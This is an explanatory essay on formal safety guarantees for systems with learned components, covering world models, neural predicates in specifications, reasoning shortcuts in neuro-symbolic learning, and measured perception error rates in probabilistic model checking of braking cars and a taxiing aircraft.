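# Learned components in formal safety models and the return of tacit judgment

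## What a formal safety guarantee states, and where learned parts enter it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have used it for decades on communication protocols, circuits and medical devices, where testing covers only a fraction of the situations that can arise. More recently, a group of AI researchers has argued that powerful AI systems should have the same kind of proof before anyone relies on them.

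A formal safety proof uses a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions change its surroundings, and a specification, which formally defines which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does, and produces a certificate, a record that other people can check. The resulting guarantee is model-relative, meaning that it holds in the real world only as far as the model does.

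Much of the appeal of a formal safety guarantee is that someone who distrusts it can read the model and the specification and argue with them, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. But parts of the model and the specification are now often learned, meaning that they were fitted to data or written by an AI system. A neural network may determine what counts as a pedestrian, or a language model may have drafted the rule that the verifier checks. These learned components also contain choices, and it is much less clear that a reader of the guarantee can find those choices.

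### How a proof about a model works

Automatic emergency braking makes a good example, because engineers have already had to argue for the safety of such systems with a neural network inside. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for the machine-learning component of a brake that reacts to pedestrians. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, went further towards proof, with a simulated car that approaches a stationary obstacle and a camera network that has to detect it. Take their equations of motion and put a pedestrian in the obstacle's place:

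d[t] = d[t−τ] − τ · v[t−τ]

v[t] = v[t−τ] − τ · b[t−τ]

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian, v the car's speed, b the braking and τ the length of one time step. In each step the distance shrinks in proportion to the car's speed, and the speed falls in proportion to the braking. A person wrote these two lines, and anyone who knows school physics can check them.

A state is a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of, in this case the distance, the speed and whether the brake is on. A transition is a move from one state to the next. Most of the work discussed here combines states and transitions in a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function δ(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and a labelling that records which basic statements are true in each state. For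 every state and available action, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to one. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

The actions can represent the system's decisions. A policy then chooses among them based on the states visited so far, and once the policy is fixed, the model becomes purely probabilistic, as *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. Actions can also represent things to which the modeller chooses not to assign a probability, such as whether the road is wet. The verifier then has to consider every way those things might turn out.

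The specification needs a language too. Cleaveland and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and their rule is short:

□ (d > L)

The box means "always", and L is the smallest allowed distance, 5 metres. The statement inside the brackets is a predicate, a symbol that is true or false of a state. The whole formula is a safety property in the technical sense, meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that the system has broken it.

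No camera is perfect, so every real car would fail a requirement that the rule hold with certainty. Probabilistic computation tree logic, whose grammar appears in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), lets the engineer set a probability threshold instead. The formula P≤0.01 [true U≤k (d ≤ L)] requires that the car have at most a 1% chance of coming within L = 5 metres of the pedestrian in the next k steps.

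A made-up example shows what the verifier does. Suppose the car starts 60 metres from the pedestrian at 20 metres per second, and each time step is half a second. Full braking cuts the speed by 8 metres per second every second, and the brake stays on once applied. The two equations then give a stopping distance of 30 metres. The car stops in time if the detector first fires at 60, 50 or 40 metres, but 30 metres is too late. If the detector finds the pedestrian nine times in ten at each distance, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the car keeps to the rule with probability 0.999.

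Suppose the model does not specify the road surface, and on a wet road the car slows by only 5 metres per second each second. Stopping then takes 45 metres. A detection at 60 metres leaves 15 to spare, but a detection at 50 leaves exactly 5, and the rule requires more than 5. Only a detection at the first look satisfies the rule, so the probability of satisfying it drops to 0.9. Because the modeller assigned no probability to rain, 0.9 goes into the certificate, and the car fails its one-in-a-hundred requirement.

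With a handful of states this is pencil work. For larger models the verifier goes backwards from the states where the outcome is settled (value 1 for a car that has stopped safely, 0 for one that has come too close) and computes for every earlier state

V(s) = min over a of Σ δ(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

the worst achievable average of the values that come next. Programs that do this are mature. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey twenty-five years of their use on airbags, pacemakers, spacecraft designs and much else, including an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than ten billion states.

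Distance and speed vary continuously, but a Markov decision process of this kind has finitely many states, so someone has to divide the road into segments and treat every position within a segment alike. A simpler model that groups many real states into one so that a program can analyse it is called an abstraction. If the abstraction allows every behaviour of the real system, and possibly more, it is a conservative over-approximation. The worst-case probability of safety in the model then can never exceed the true probability, so a dangerous car cannot look safe, though a safe one may look dangerous.

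Engineers know how to build such abstractions for hand-written motion and control. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, nobody had a method backed by a proof for the camera and its network, because the network is so complicated and the weather varies so much.

Over-approximation also has a drawback that its advocates tend to mention late. A model that allows everything is perfectly conservative, but it can't be used to prove that a system is safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the main paper on safety guarantees for AI. In a comment on a later defence of the idea, he called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible for the systems that matter. Braking is an easier case than most because a few equations cover the physics. The disagreement is about how far beyond such cases the method will work.

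### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The main paper is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. They use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that share three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Before an AI system in this family can act on the world, its proposed outputs go to the verifier, which lets them through only with a proof that they satisfy the specification to within some bound.

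This approach contrasts with current practice, which relies mostly on testing models for bad behaviour and patching what turns up. ARIA, the British research agency that funds a programme on formal safety guarantees, notes in its programme thesis that an evaluation can reveal a problem, but finding none gives very little confidence that none exists.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's co-authors, sets out the two claims by the framework's advocates that matter most for learned components. The first is that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the real world that may be wrong, and this one at least makes them explicit, in models that people can audit. The second is that different people can audit the specification, including people outside the company that built the system. The post contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a training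 method that steers a language model with a written list of principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it is hard to tell how they translate into the model's behaviour. The co-author concedes that an auditable specification does not by itself close the gap between what people want and what they wrote down. Critics argue that the framework only moves the hard problem into the model and the specification.

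*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses an older distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). A certificate addresses the first question. The claims about explicitness and audit concern the second, because they are reasons to expect that people will notice when a model or a rule is wrong, and they depend on what people can read.

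Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that world models come in very different grades, and they rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0 has no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that human scientists have proposed.
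- Level 3 is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps produced with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4 is a model that comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5 drops the model and asks that the specification hold in every possible world.

Learning has a place in three of the six levels. At level 1 it supplies the whole model, a simulator. A reviewer can run the simulator and look at its predictions, but it contains no explicit statements to dispute. The causal models at level 2 do contain such statements, in the form of named variables and arrows between them. But there are a great many of these models, and the check applies to the generator that produces them. People have to choose which human-made models to test it against and how much credence is enough. A level 3 model may contain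 exactly the same text as a level 2 model, but experts have read all of it, so its higher rank reflects human work on the model more than its mathematics.

Some real models are hard to place on the ladder. The co-author's defence mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. The contact between the soft rubber of the bat and the ball was the hardest thing to simulate, so the engineers represented it with three extra springs and fitted the simulation to data. An expert can read and object to the choice of three springs, but the fitted numbers are harder to judge this way, and the post acknowledges that the abstraction has no certified bound on its error. It suggests a monitor that compares predictions with what happens and switches to a backup controller when they diverge.

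The scale for specifications is longer, from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete statement of everything people might want in any context. Two kinds of specification between those ends contain learned material. The first is a formula in ordinary logic in which some of the symbols are neural networks. "Never come within 5 metres of a pedestrian" has a precise logical form, but if a network determines whether something is a pedestrian, the verifier takes the network's output as given. Logicians call such a symbol uninterpreted, meaning that the verifier can reason with it but has no definition of it. The second is a specification that an AI system synthesises and people then audit. Every symbol in it may have a plain meaning, but it has no human author who knows why each clause is there.

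The paper defines "guaranteed safe" approaches as those with all three components, so an approach at level 0 on either scale falls outside the family. A system with learned content can still qualify. In defending the framework, the co-author relies on frontier AI to help write world models, because writing them by hand would take far too long, and prefers models that humans can audit to black boxes. Whether the framework can incorporate learned components and still have explicitness as an advantage depends on what "explicit" means.

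### Explicit assumptions and tacit judgments

A choice is an explicit assumption if a reviewer can state it from the documents that come with the guarantee, contest it by naming an alternative and giving a reason for it, and see what it changes by substituting the alternative and getting a new verdict. A choice that affects the verdict but appears nowhere in what the reviewer reads is a tacit judgment.

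The choice made in the rule □ (d > L) is visible, and anyone can test it. A reviewer might think that a car which stops at exactly 5 metres should pass, and propose replacing > with ≥. On the wet road of the example, detection at 50 metres would then be good enough, the worst-case probability would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and the car that failed its requirement would just meet it. In the Bluetooth analysis described in the survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the analysts tested their assumptions on a larger scale by building several models and measuring how much the results depended on the assumptions in each.

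The multiplication 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 is correct only if a miss at 60 metres makes a miss at 50 no more likely. The network may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat every time, and if misses always repeat like that, the dry-road figure is 0.9 instead of 0.999. The independence of misses follows from the model's structure, though the example's description did not mention it. The next step depends only on the present state, and the state does not include what the pedestrian is wearing. A specialist would quickly notice this assumption but a city official reading the certificate would not, so the same choice can be explicit for one reader and tacit for another. People who write models by hand make tacit judgments all the time, even when no neural network is involved.

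Many choices in learned components fall between the two definitions. If a company publishes every weight of its detector, it has in a sense fully disclosed the rule by which the detector distinguishes a pedestrian from a statue, but nobody can state that rule. A reviewer can still swap in another detector and see the verdict change, so the answer to the third question is partly yes, while the answer to the first is no.

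### Four places where learning enters the brake

The complete braking system has a hand-written model of the car's motion, a learned pedestrian detector, a table of measured detection rates, and a safety rule that a language model drafted from an engineer's instructions.

The first learned component is the grounding of the predicate "a pedestrian is ahead", the procedure that decides from camera images whether the predicate is true. This procedure is a neural network. In the car that Cleaveland and colleagues studied, it is a version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and the car does not brake if the network detects nothing. The people who labelled the training images had to decide whether a child on a scooter, a man pushing a bicycle or a figure on a poster counted as a pedestrian. Their decisions are now part of what "pedestrian" means in the specification, but the formula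 is the same whatever they decided.

Detection rates are the second place where learned parts enter the guarantee. A verifier cannot analyse millions of weights and every possible street, so engineers run the detector on labelled images, count how often it succeeds at each distance, and enter the frequencies in the Markov decision process as transition probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list integrating machine-learning components among their field's current challenges, and cite work that accounts for the uncertainty of learned perception when verifying mobile robots and a driver-attention monitor. A reviewer can read, question and replace a rate of 0.9, but can see the choice of streets, weather and pedestrians behind it only if someone recorded that choice.

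The third place where a learned part can enter is the model of the pedestrian's movement, which the original study did not need because its obstacle stands still. A cautious modeller can let the pedestrian move in any direction at up to running speed and have the verifier assume the worst, but then hardly any car that drives past a pavement at normal speed will pass verification. The tempting alternative is a network trained on recordings of people crossing roads. The network then takes over part of the world model's main task, predicting what happens next, so its errors bear directly on the proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it, to give a verifier something to work on, and cites earlier research in which the abstraction's error could be measured. A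 reviewer would then know how large that error is, but not why the network expects a given pedestrian to stop at the kerb.

The last of the four learned parts is the rule, which is also the easiest to read. Suppose the engineer asks a language model for a formula that keeps the car from hitting people, and gets back □ (d > L) with L set to 5 metres. A reviewer can ask why L is 5 and not 3, and find out what 3 would do. A missing clause is harder to notice. A car that brakes hard at every shadow satisfies the formula, and so does a car that never leaves the garage. If the engineer meant to forbid either behaviour, the verifier can't detect the omission.

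## Neural classifiers that give predicates their meaning

The rule □ (d > L) mentions only a distance. A car that also meets dogs, plastic bags and shop-window dummies needs a rule about pedestrians in particular, and an engineer might write it like this:

□ (pedestrian → brake)

The arrow means "if ... then", so the car has to brake at every moment when a pedestrian is ahead. As with the emergency brake, a neural network determines for each camera image whether "pedestrian" is true.

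### From a symbol to a verdict

The network takes an image and computes a score between 0 and 1. An engineer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the predicate counts as true when the score reaches it. The condition inside the brackets is then false for that image if "pedestrian" is true and the car does not brake, and true otherwise.

A hypothetical example shows how much happens before the formula is applied. Networks A and B both detect pedestrians, but the people who labelled B's training images counted anyone on a scooter as a vehicle.

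| Image | Score from A | Score from B | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on a crossing | 0.95 | 0.97 | yes |
| Child on a scooter | 0.60 | 0.20 | no |
| Figure on a poster | 0.40 | 0.10 | no |
| Empty road | 0.05 | 0.02 | no |

With network A and a threshold of 0.5, the child counts as a pedestrian, so the car breaks the rule by driving on. The car keeps the rule if the threshold is raised to 0.7, or if network B replaces network A at 0.5. The formula's text and the car's behavior are the same in all three cases, but the claim is different in the last two because the rule no longer covers the child.

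A higher threshold makes this rule easier to satisfy because "pedestrian" comes before the arrow. If the network never detects a pedestrian, every car satisfies the rule, which is vacuously true because its condition is never met. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes trained networks that satisfy their logical constraints trivially in this way, and finds that the problem is worst when the constraints supply most of the training signal.

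Raising the threshold has the opposite effect when the predicate comes after the arrow. Suppose a second rule, □ (emergency stop → pedestrian), forbids needless emergency stops. A higher threshold makes this rule harder to satisfy. If both rules use the same network, no single threshold is cautious for both, so a reviewer has to check every place where the predicate occurs.

### Networks inside the specification

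Nobody knows how to define a stop sign in terms of pixels. If someone did, there would be no need to train a detector. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed putting a trained detector into the formula instead. They call it a specification network, and they call their language for such formulas NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. Their main example concerns a network f that steers a car and a network g that detects stop signs:

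{x₁ = x₂}

y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)

{y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first line is a precondition that gives both networks the same image. The second runs the networks and stores their outputs. The third requires the verifier to prove that f decelerates whenever g outputs yes.

To prove it, the verifier translates both networks into equations. Each artificial neuron v gets a variable X_v and an equation,

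X_v = α(Σ w · X_v′),

which takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and passes it through a simple function α. (In the commonest kind of network, α replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones alone.) All the equations together describe exactly what the two networks compute. A solver then searches for an image that satisfies the precondition and the equations but violates the third line. If it finds one, the engineers have a counterexample to look at. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible image, including images that no camera has ever taken.

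The theorem, however, is only that f decelerates for every image that g classifies as a stop sign, whether or not the image shows one. If g misses signs covered in snow, f may drive past them and the proof still holds. If g mistakes a red balloon for a sign, the theorem requires f to brake for the balloon, so a counterexample may result from an error in g. The worst case is a blind spot that f and g share, because the verification would not reveal it.

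NESAL gives the verifier a complete definition of "stop sign", including every weight in the classifier, rather than leaving it as an uninterpreted symbol, but the human reader still has no definition of the term.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on adequate specification networks, and they suggest three sources. Engineers can train their own, using different data from the network under verification and preferably a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. Researchers and companies could share networks in public repositories. Regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could issue reference networks. The paper does not give a test for whether a network is adequate. Training on separate data helps against accidental gaps, but two teams that follow the same labelling instructions will reproduce any gap in those instructions. A regulator's network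 might share that gap too, though it would at least give everyone the same network to criticise.

The experiments used very small networks, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The most interesting of the 2,200 verification tasks tested whether a classifier always assigns an image to a class when a specialised detector for that class accepts it. On traffic signs, the verifier proved this for every network. The paper suggests that the low resolution may have made this easy. It reports no accuracy for the detectors, so the result is hard to interpret, because the property would also hold for a detector that rejected every image.

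Solvers have since become much more powerful, and some handle networks with millions of neurons. But Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) caution in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that guarantees for neural networks often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. A faster solver would allow a larger and probably better g, but it would not show that g is right.

### From metres to network inputs

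Some concepts do have exact definitions, and even then the definition may not be in a form the network can use. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, illustrate this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and its strength changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network reads the current measurement x and the previous one y, and adjusts the car's sideways velocity by c(x, y). The car stays on the road if the network meets this requirement whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25:

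| c(x, y) + 2x − y | < 1.25

The expression 2x − y is roughly where the car would be next if it repeated its last sideways movement. The network's correction has to bring that projected position to within 1.25 metres of the centre. Sensor errors can add at most 0.75 metres (0.25 for each reading, with the current reading counted twice), and a change in the wind can add 1 metre. The total is 3 metres, half the width of the road. An engineer who has never trained a neural network can check this sum on paper.

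But the network doesn't receive metres. It works best with numbers between 0 and 1, so the program converts each reading with the formula (x + 4) / 8. Written for the converted readings a and b, which now lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, the same requirement on the network f becomes

| f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4 | < 1.25

It would take some effort to recognise a road in this. An image classifier would need a variable for every pixel.

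Daggitt and colleagues split the proof into three lemmas. The first is that any controller that meets the requirement in metres keeps the car on the road. The second is that any network that meets the converted requirement also meets the one in metres, once the conversion is in place. The third is that this particular trained network meets the converted requirement. Proof assistants, in which a person guides a computer through a proof, work well for the first lemma, and automatic solvers work well for the third. Neither works well for the second, and Daggitt and colleagues call this missing link the embedding gap.

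Engineers usually bridge the gap by writing the specification three times, for training, for the solver and for the proof assistant, and judging informally that the versions agree. That judgment is tacit because none of the files records it. With the Vehicle tool, the engineer writes the requirement once, in metres, together with the conversion, and a compiler produces the other versions. Anyone who doubts the constants 4 and 8 can find and change them on one line.

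This works because the conversion is a formula. There is no such formula for "pedestrian", so an engineer who uses Vehicle to state a property about pedestrians in camera images will again have to take the definition from a trained network or a finite set of labelled pictures. The bound of 0.25 on the sensor error also has no easy counterpart for a camera, which is one reason engineers often put measured error rates into the model instead.

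### Reasoning shortcuts

The stop-sign detector g learns from images that people have labelled "stop sign" or "no stop sign". Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so designers of neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, often label only the final decision. A network called the concept extractor predicts which concepts are present, a fixed rule turns those concepts into a decision, and training adjusts the extractor until the decisions match the labels.

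The rule may not force the concepts to have their intended meanings, although that is the hope. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the research by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), explains why. An extractor can take a reasoning shortcut, which means that it gets every decision right and complies fully with the rule but attaches the wrong meaning to the concepts.

For example, a car might have the rule "brake if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and training images labelled only "brake" or "go". A pedestrian and a red light can each be present or absent, so there are four true situations. The table shows three of the ways an extractor might report them.

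| True situation | Intended report | Pedestrians reported as red lights | The two concepts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Red light only | red light | red light | pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Both | both | red light | both |

All three columns lead to the correct decision in every row. The label "go" fits only one report, "neither", so an extractor that fits the labels has to report the empty road correctly. The label "brake" fits three reports, so each of the three braking situations can map to any of them, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from true situations to reports. One is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts. Without labels, there would be 4⁴ = 256 maps. In general, a label that fits M combinations of concepts multiplies the count by M to the power M.

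The count applies when all four situations occur in training and the extractor is flexible enough to learn any map. More images of the same kind would therefore not help. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. Here, the rule is symmetric because it treats "pedestrian" and "red light" alike. If the training labels had distinguished all four situations, only the intended map would fit.

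As long as the car uses only this rule, none of the shortcuts does any harm on the road. Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts are not a problem if all anyone wants is accurate decisions that comply with the rule. Shortcuts can do harm when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine moving the extractor into an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the new rule allows the ambulance to drive on whenever there is no pedestrian, and the extractor reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive at a pedestrian.

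Of the 27 maps, 15 fail in this way, sending the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. A pedestrian is present in two of the four situations, and in each of these, two of the three permitted reports mention a pedestrian. The situation "red light only" can have any of three reports, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 maps never miss a pedestrian. Of these 12, 8 make the ambulance wait at a red light with nobody in the road, and only 4 get every situation right. These figures are counts of maps and not probabilities, because training doesn't pick among the 27 at random.

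Suppose a verifier checks the ambulance against □ (pedestrian → brake) and uses the same extractor to ground "pedestrian". In the fatal situation, the extractor detects no pedestrian, so the rule does not require braking and the ambulance passes verification. A separate specification network trained on images labelled "pedestrian" would expose the failure, because the solver could find an image that this network classifies as a pedestrian but for which the ambulance does not brake. This is probably the best argument for the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend.

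The detector in the emergency brake learned from images in which people had marked the pedestrians, so it has less of this ambiguity. Shortcuts are mainly a danger for systems that learn concepts indirectly, from decisions.

### What happened on driving data

The 27 maps show what training permits, but it takes experiments to find out whether real networks learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues first tried simple tasks, with training data that covered every combination of concepts. One task was to say whether the sum of three binary digits is odd or even. With each of three neuro-symbolic methods, they trained 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and all 90 learned a shortcut.

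They then used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images labeled for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 concepts such as "road clear". They tested DeepProbLog, a system that guarantees its decisions follow from the concepts and the rules. The table below gives F1 scores (maximum 100), which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The entropy penalty in the table pushes the network to spread its predictions over more combinations of concepts.

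| Training | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All three | 68.3 | 61.7 |

An engineer who chose among these models by their driving decisions would pick the second and get much worse concepts than concept labels could have provided. The model trained only on action labels complied with every traffic rule as its own concepts defined it. For some actions, it output the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

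Even with concept labels, the concept score stays near 60, so a good part of the error must have causes other than shortcuts, such as difficult images and bad labels. For "turn left", concept labels failed to prevent the collapse because annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in a large set of images where they were needed to explain the turn.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) later assembled tasks with known shortcuts, including BDD-OIA and a simulated version of it, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They concluded that obtaining good concepts is far from solved for purely neural systems as well. Their suite includes a program that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows before anyone trains a model. A reviewer could usefully ask for this estimate, since it requires only the rule, the concepts and a description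 of the training data.

### Remedies and their costs

Labelling the concepts can rule out shortcuts completely, but in the worst case the labels must cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and go wrong on the rest. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts give about two million combinations, although traffic rules and common sense exclude many of them. A large pre-trained vision model could supply the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that this introduces noise. It also adds another learned component whose criteria for what counts as a pedestrian nobody has written down.

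Training on a second task can also rule out some shortcuts. If the training data for the car had included emergencies, only 4 of the 27 maps would have fitted the data, and the three remaining shortcuts would only have been wrong about the traffic light when a pedestrian was present. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it learned to add the digits and 37.6 when it learned to multiply them, but 99.8 when it learned both together. This approach requires a second set of labels, and someone has to think of a task that separates the right concepts. Predicting whether the first digit is larger than the second, for example, would still leave some shortcuts.

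Experts can also add a constraint to the rule, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights then violates the constraint when a pedestrian appears next to a green light. Adding a constraint requires expertise more than data, and it isn't always possible. For example, nobody can add a constraint to the rules of arithmetic to help a network recognise digits.

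The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs far fewer labels. Its network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, averages the points of a concept's labelled examples into a prototype, and classifies a new image by its distance from the prototypes. With a single labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on one digit task and from 25 to 94 on a task with coloured shapes. A reviewer could look at one picture per concept and object to it, which is impossible with a hundred thousand. However, the method relies on images of the same concept ending up close together, which is a demanding requirement for street scenes. The paper reports significant gains on BDD-OIA, but according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, no method tried on that dataset, including this one, prevents all the shortcuts.

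Remedies that need no extra labels take less work but are weaker. Making the network reconstruct the image from its concepts stops it from merging two concepts but not from swapping them, and a whole street is hard to reconstruct. Processing each object separately works very well for digits, and in the 2023 experiments it left no models with shortcuts when the training data was complete. On a street, however, a detector must first find the objects, and its outputs raise the same doubts about meaning.

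A method called bears makes shortcuts easier to detect by training an ensemble of five to ten extractors and encouraging them to fit the same labels in different ways. If some detect a pedestrian where others detect a red light, the ensemble's average becomes uncertain about both concepts, while it stays confident about green lights, on which they all agree. This doesn't repair the concepts, and it requires training several networks instead of one. But it shows people which symbols in the rule they can't rely on, and where a few extra labels would help most.

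### The choices inside a classifier

A detector trained on direct labels avoids most of the ambiguity of the 27 maps, but it still contains the judgments of the people who made it, including their choice of concepts. A system with one concept for "pedestrian" can't have a stricter rule for children, and the formula □ (pedestrian → brake) doesn't show whether anyone considered one.

Someone also decided what the labels mean. In the made-up example, the decision to count scooter riders as vehicles alone made a failing car pass. If the company publishes its labelling instructions, a reviewer can read and dispute that decision, and measure its effect by relabelling the images and training again. But instructions only record what annotators should have done. On BDD-OIA, the problem with "turn left" was in the labels themselves, and researchers found it when they compared the true and reported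 concepts for each action.

Annotators also disagree. Suppose five people look at a figure half hidden behind a van, and three of them mark a pedestrian. A data set that keeps only the majority view records a pedestrian with the same certainty as it would for an adult in full daylight, and a reviewer who receives it can't recover the two dissenting votes. The developer could keep all five votes with little effort and train the network to predict the share of people who would say yes, which is 0.6 in this case.

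The selection of images can matter as much as the labels. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add handwritten digits but showed them only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. One method scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Every label was correct, but the training set lacked the pairs that would have revealed the confusion, and a reader of the set would have had to notice that they were missing. The same problem is larger with street images, because nobody can list all the combinations of people, clothing, weather and light that a data set ought to contain.

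The threshold is the easiest of these choices to make explicit, because it is a single number that a reviewer can change before running the verifier again. Xie and colleagues did something similar with a second kind of specification network, which determines whether an image resembles the training data closely enough for the guarantee to apply. They repeated their tests with ten cut-offs for this resemblance. A smaller cut-off excludes more images, so the property becomes easier to prove but covers less of the world.

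The right threshold for a pedestrian detector depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one pedestrian, which no calculation can determine. If the network predicts the share of annotators who would say yes, the threshold also determines how the car responds when they disagree. At 0.5, the car brakes for the figure behind the van, which most of them would call a pedestrian, but at 0.7 it drives on. At 0.2, it brakes whenever at least one in five annotators would see a pedestrian.

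## Measured error rates used as parameters of a probabilistic model

Once engineers have chosen a threshold, they can count the detector's mistakes on labelled images. The emergency brake's detection rates come from such counts. Engineers can also use the counts to verify a system without analysing its network. They replace the camera and the network in the model with a table of error probabilities, which gives the probability of each output the network might return in each state of the world. The controller and the equations of motion stay as people wrote them, and a probabilistic model checker can then analyse the whole system.

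The table has a few dozen entries regardless of the network's size, and an engineer can fill it in without access to the weights. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) can take its probabilities from the network because a language model already outputs a probability for each next word. A camera system's error rates, however, have to come from tests, so the verdict depends on the test images and on how the engineer converted the results into probabilities.

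### An aircraft on a taxiway

Most later work builds on *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023). Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray had used similar tables in 2021, and several members of the 2023 team had already used them to design controllers. The 2023 study examined an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on.

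The team divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into left, straight and right. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its answers. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

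Engineers call such a table a confusion matrix, and many compute one anyway when they evaluate a network. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the model. For example, an aircraft heading straight appears to be heading left with probability 2,139 / 7,035 = 0.304.

Boeing specified that the aircraft should never move more than 8 metres from the centre line and that its heading should never deviate by more than 35 degrees. The model checker computes the probability of each violation. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight, so with perfect perception it would continue straight. With the measured error rates, it goes straight with probability 0.61, left with probability 0.12 and right with probability 0.27. After a mistaken right turn, the probability that the next estimates make the controller turn right again is 0.037, and this second turn takes the aircraft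 past 35 degrees. The probability of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

The paper plots its results as curves and publishes the model's code, so anyone can recompute them. Over the first three control steps, the probability of turning too far comes to about 1.7%, and the probability of leaving the taxiway to about 0.9%. Both are far too high for an aircraft, but TaxiNet was an early prototype that identified the aircraft's strip correctly only 62% of the time. Boeing was more interested in trends than in exact probabilities, and used the confusion matrices to retrain the network.

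Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that uses the activity of certain neurons to reject images TaxiNet is likely to get wrong. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it hands over to the pilot. About 82% of the images passed. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 76% on these images, compared with 70% on the full set, and both kinds of failure became less likely in the model.

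The paper explicitly assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time and that the test images are independent samples from that mix. It describes its analysis as closer to average-case than worst-case.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

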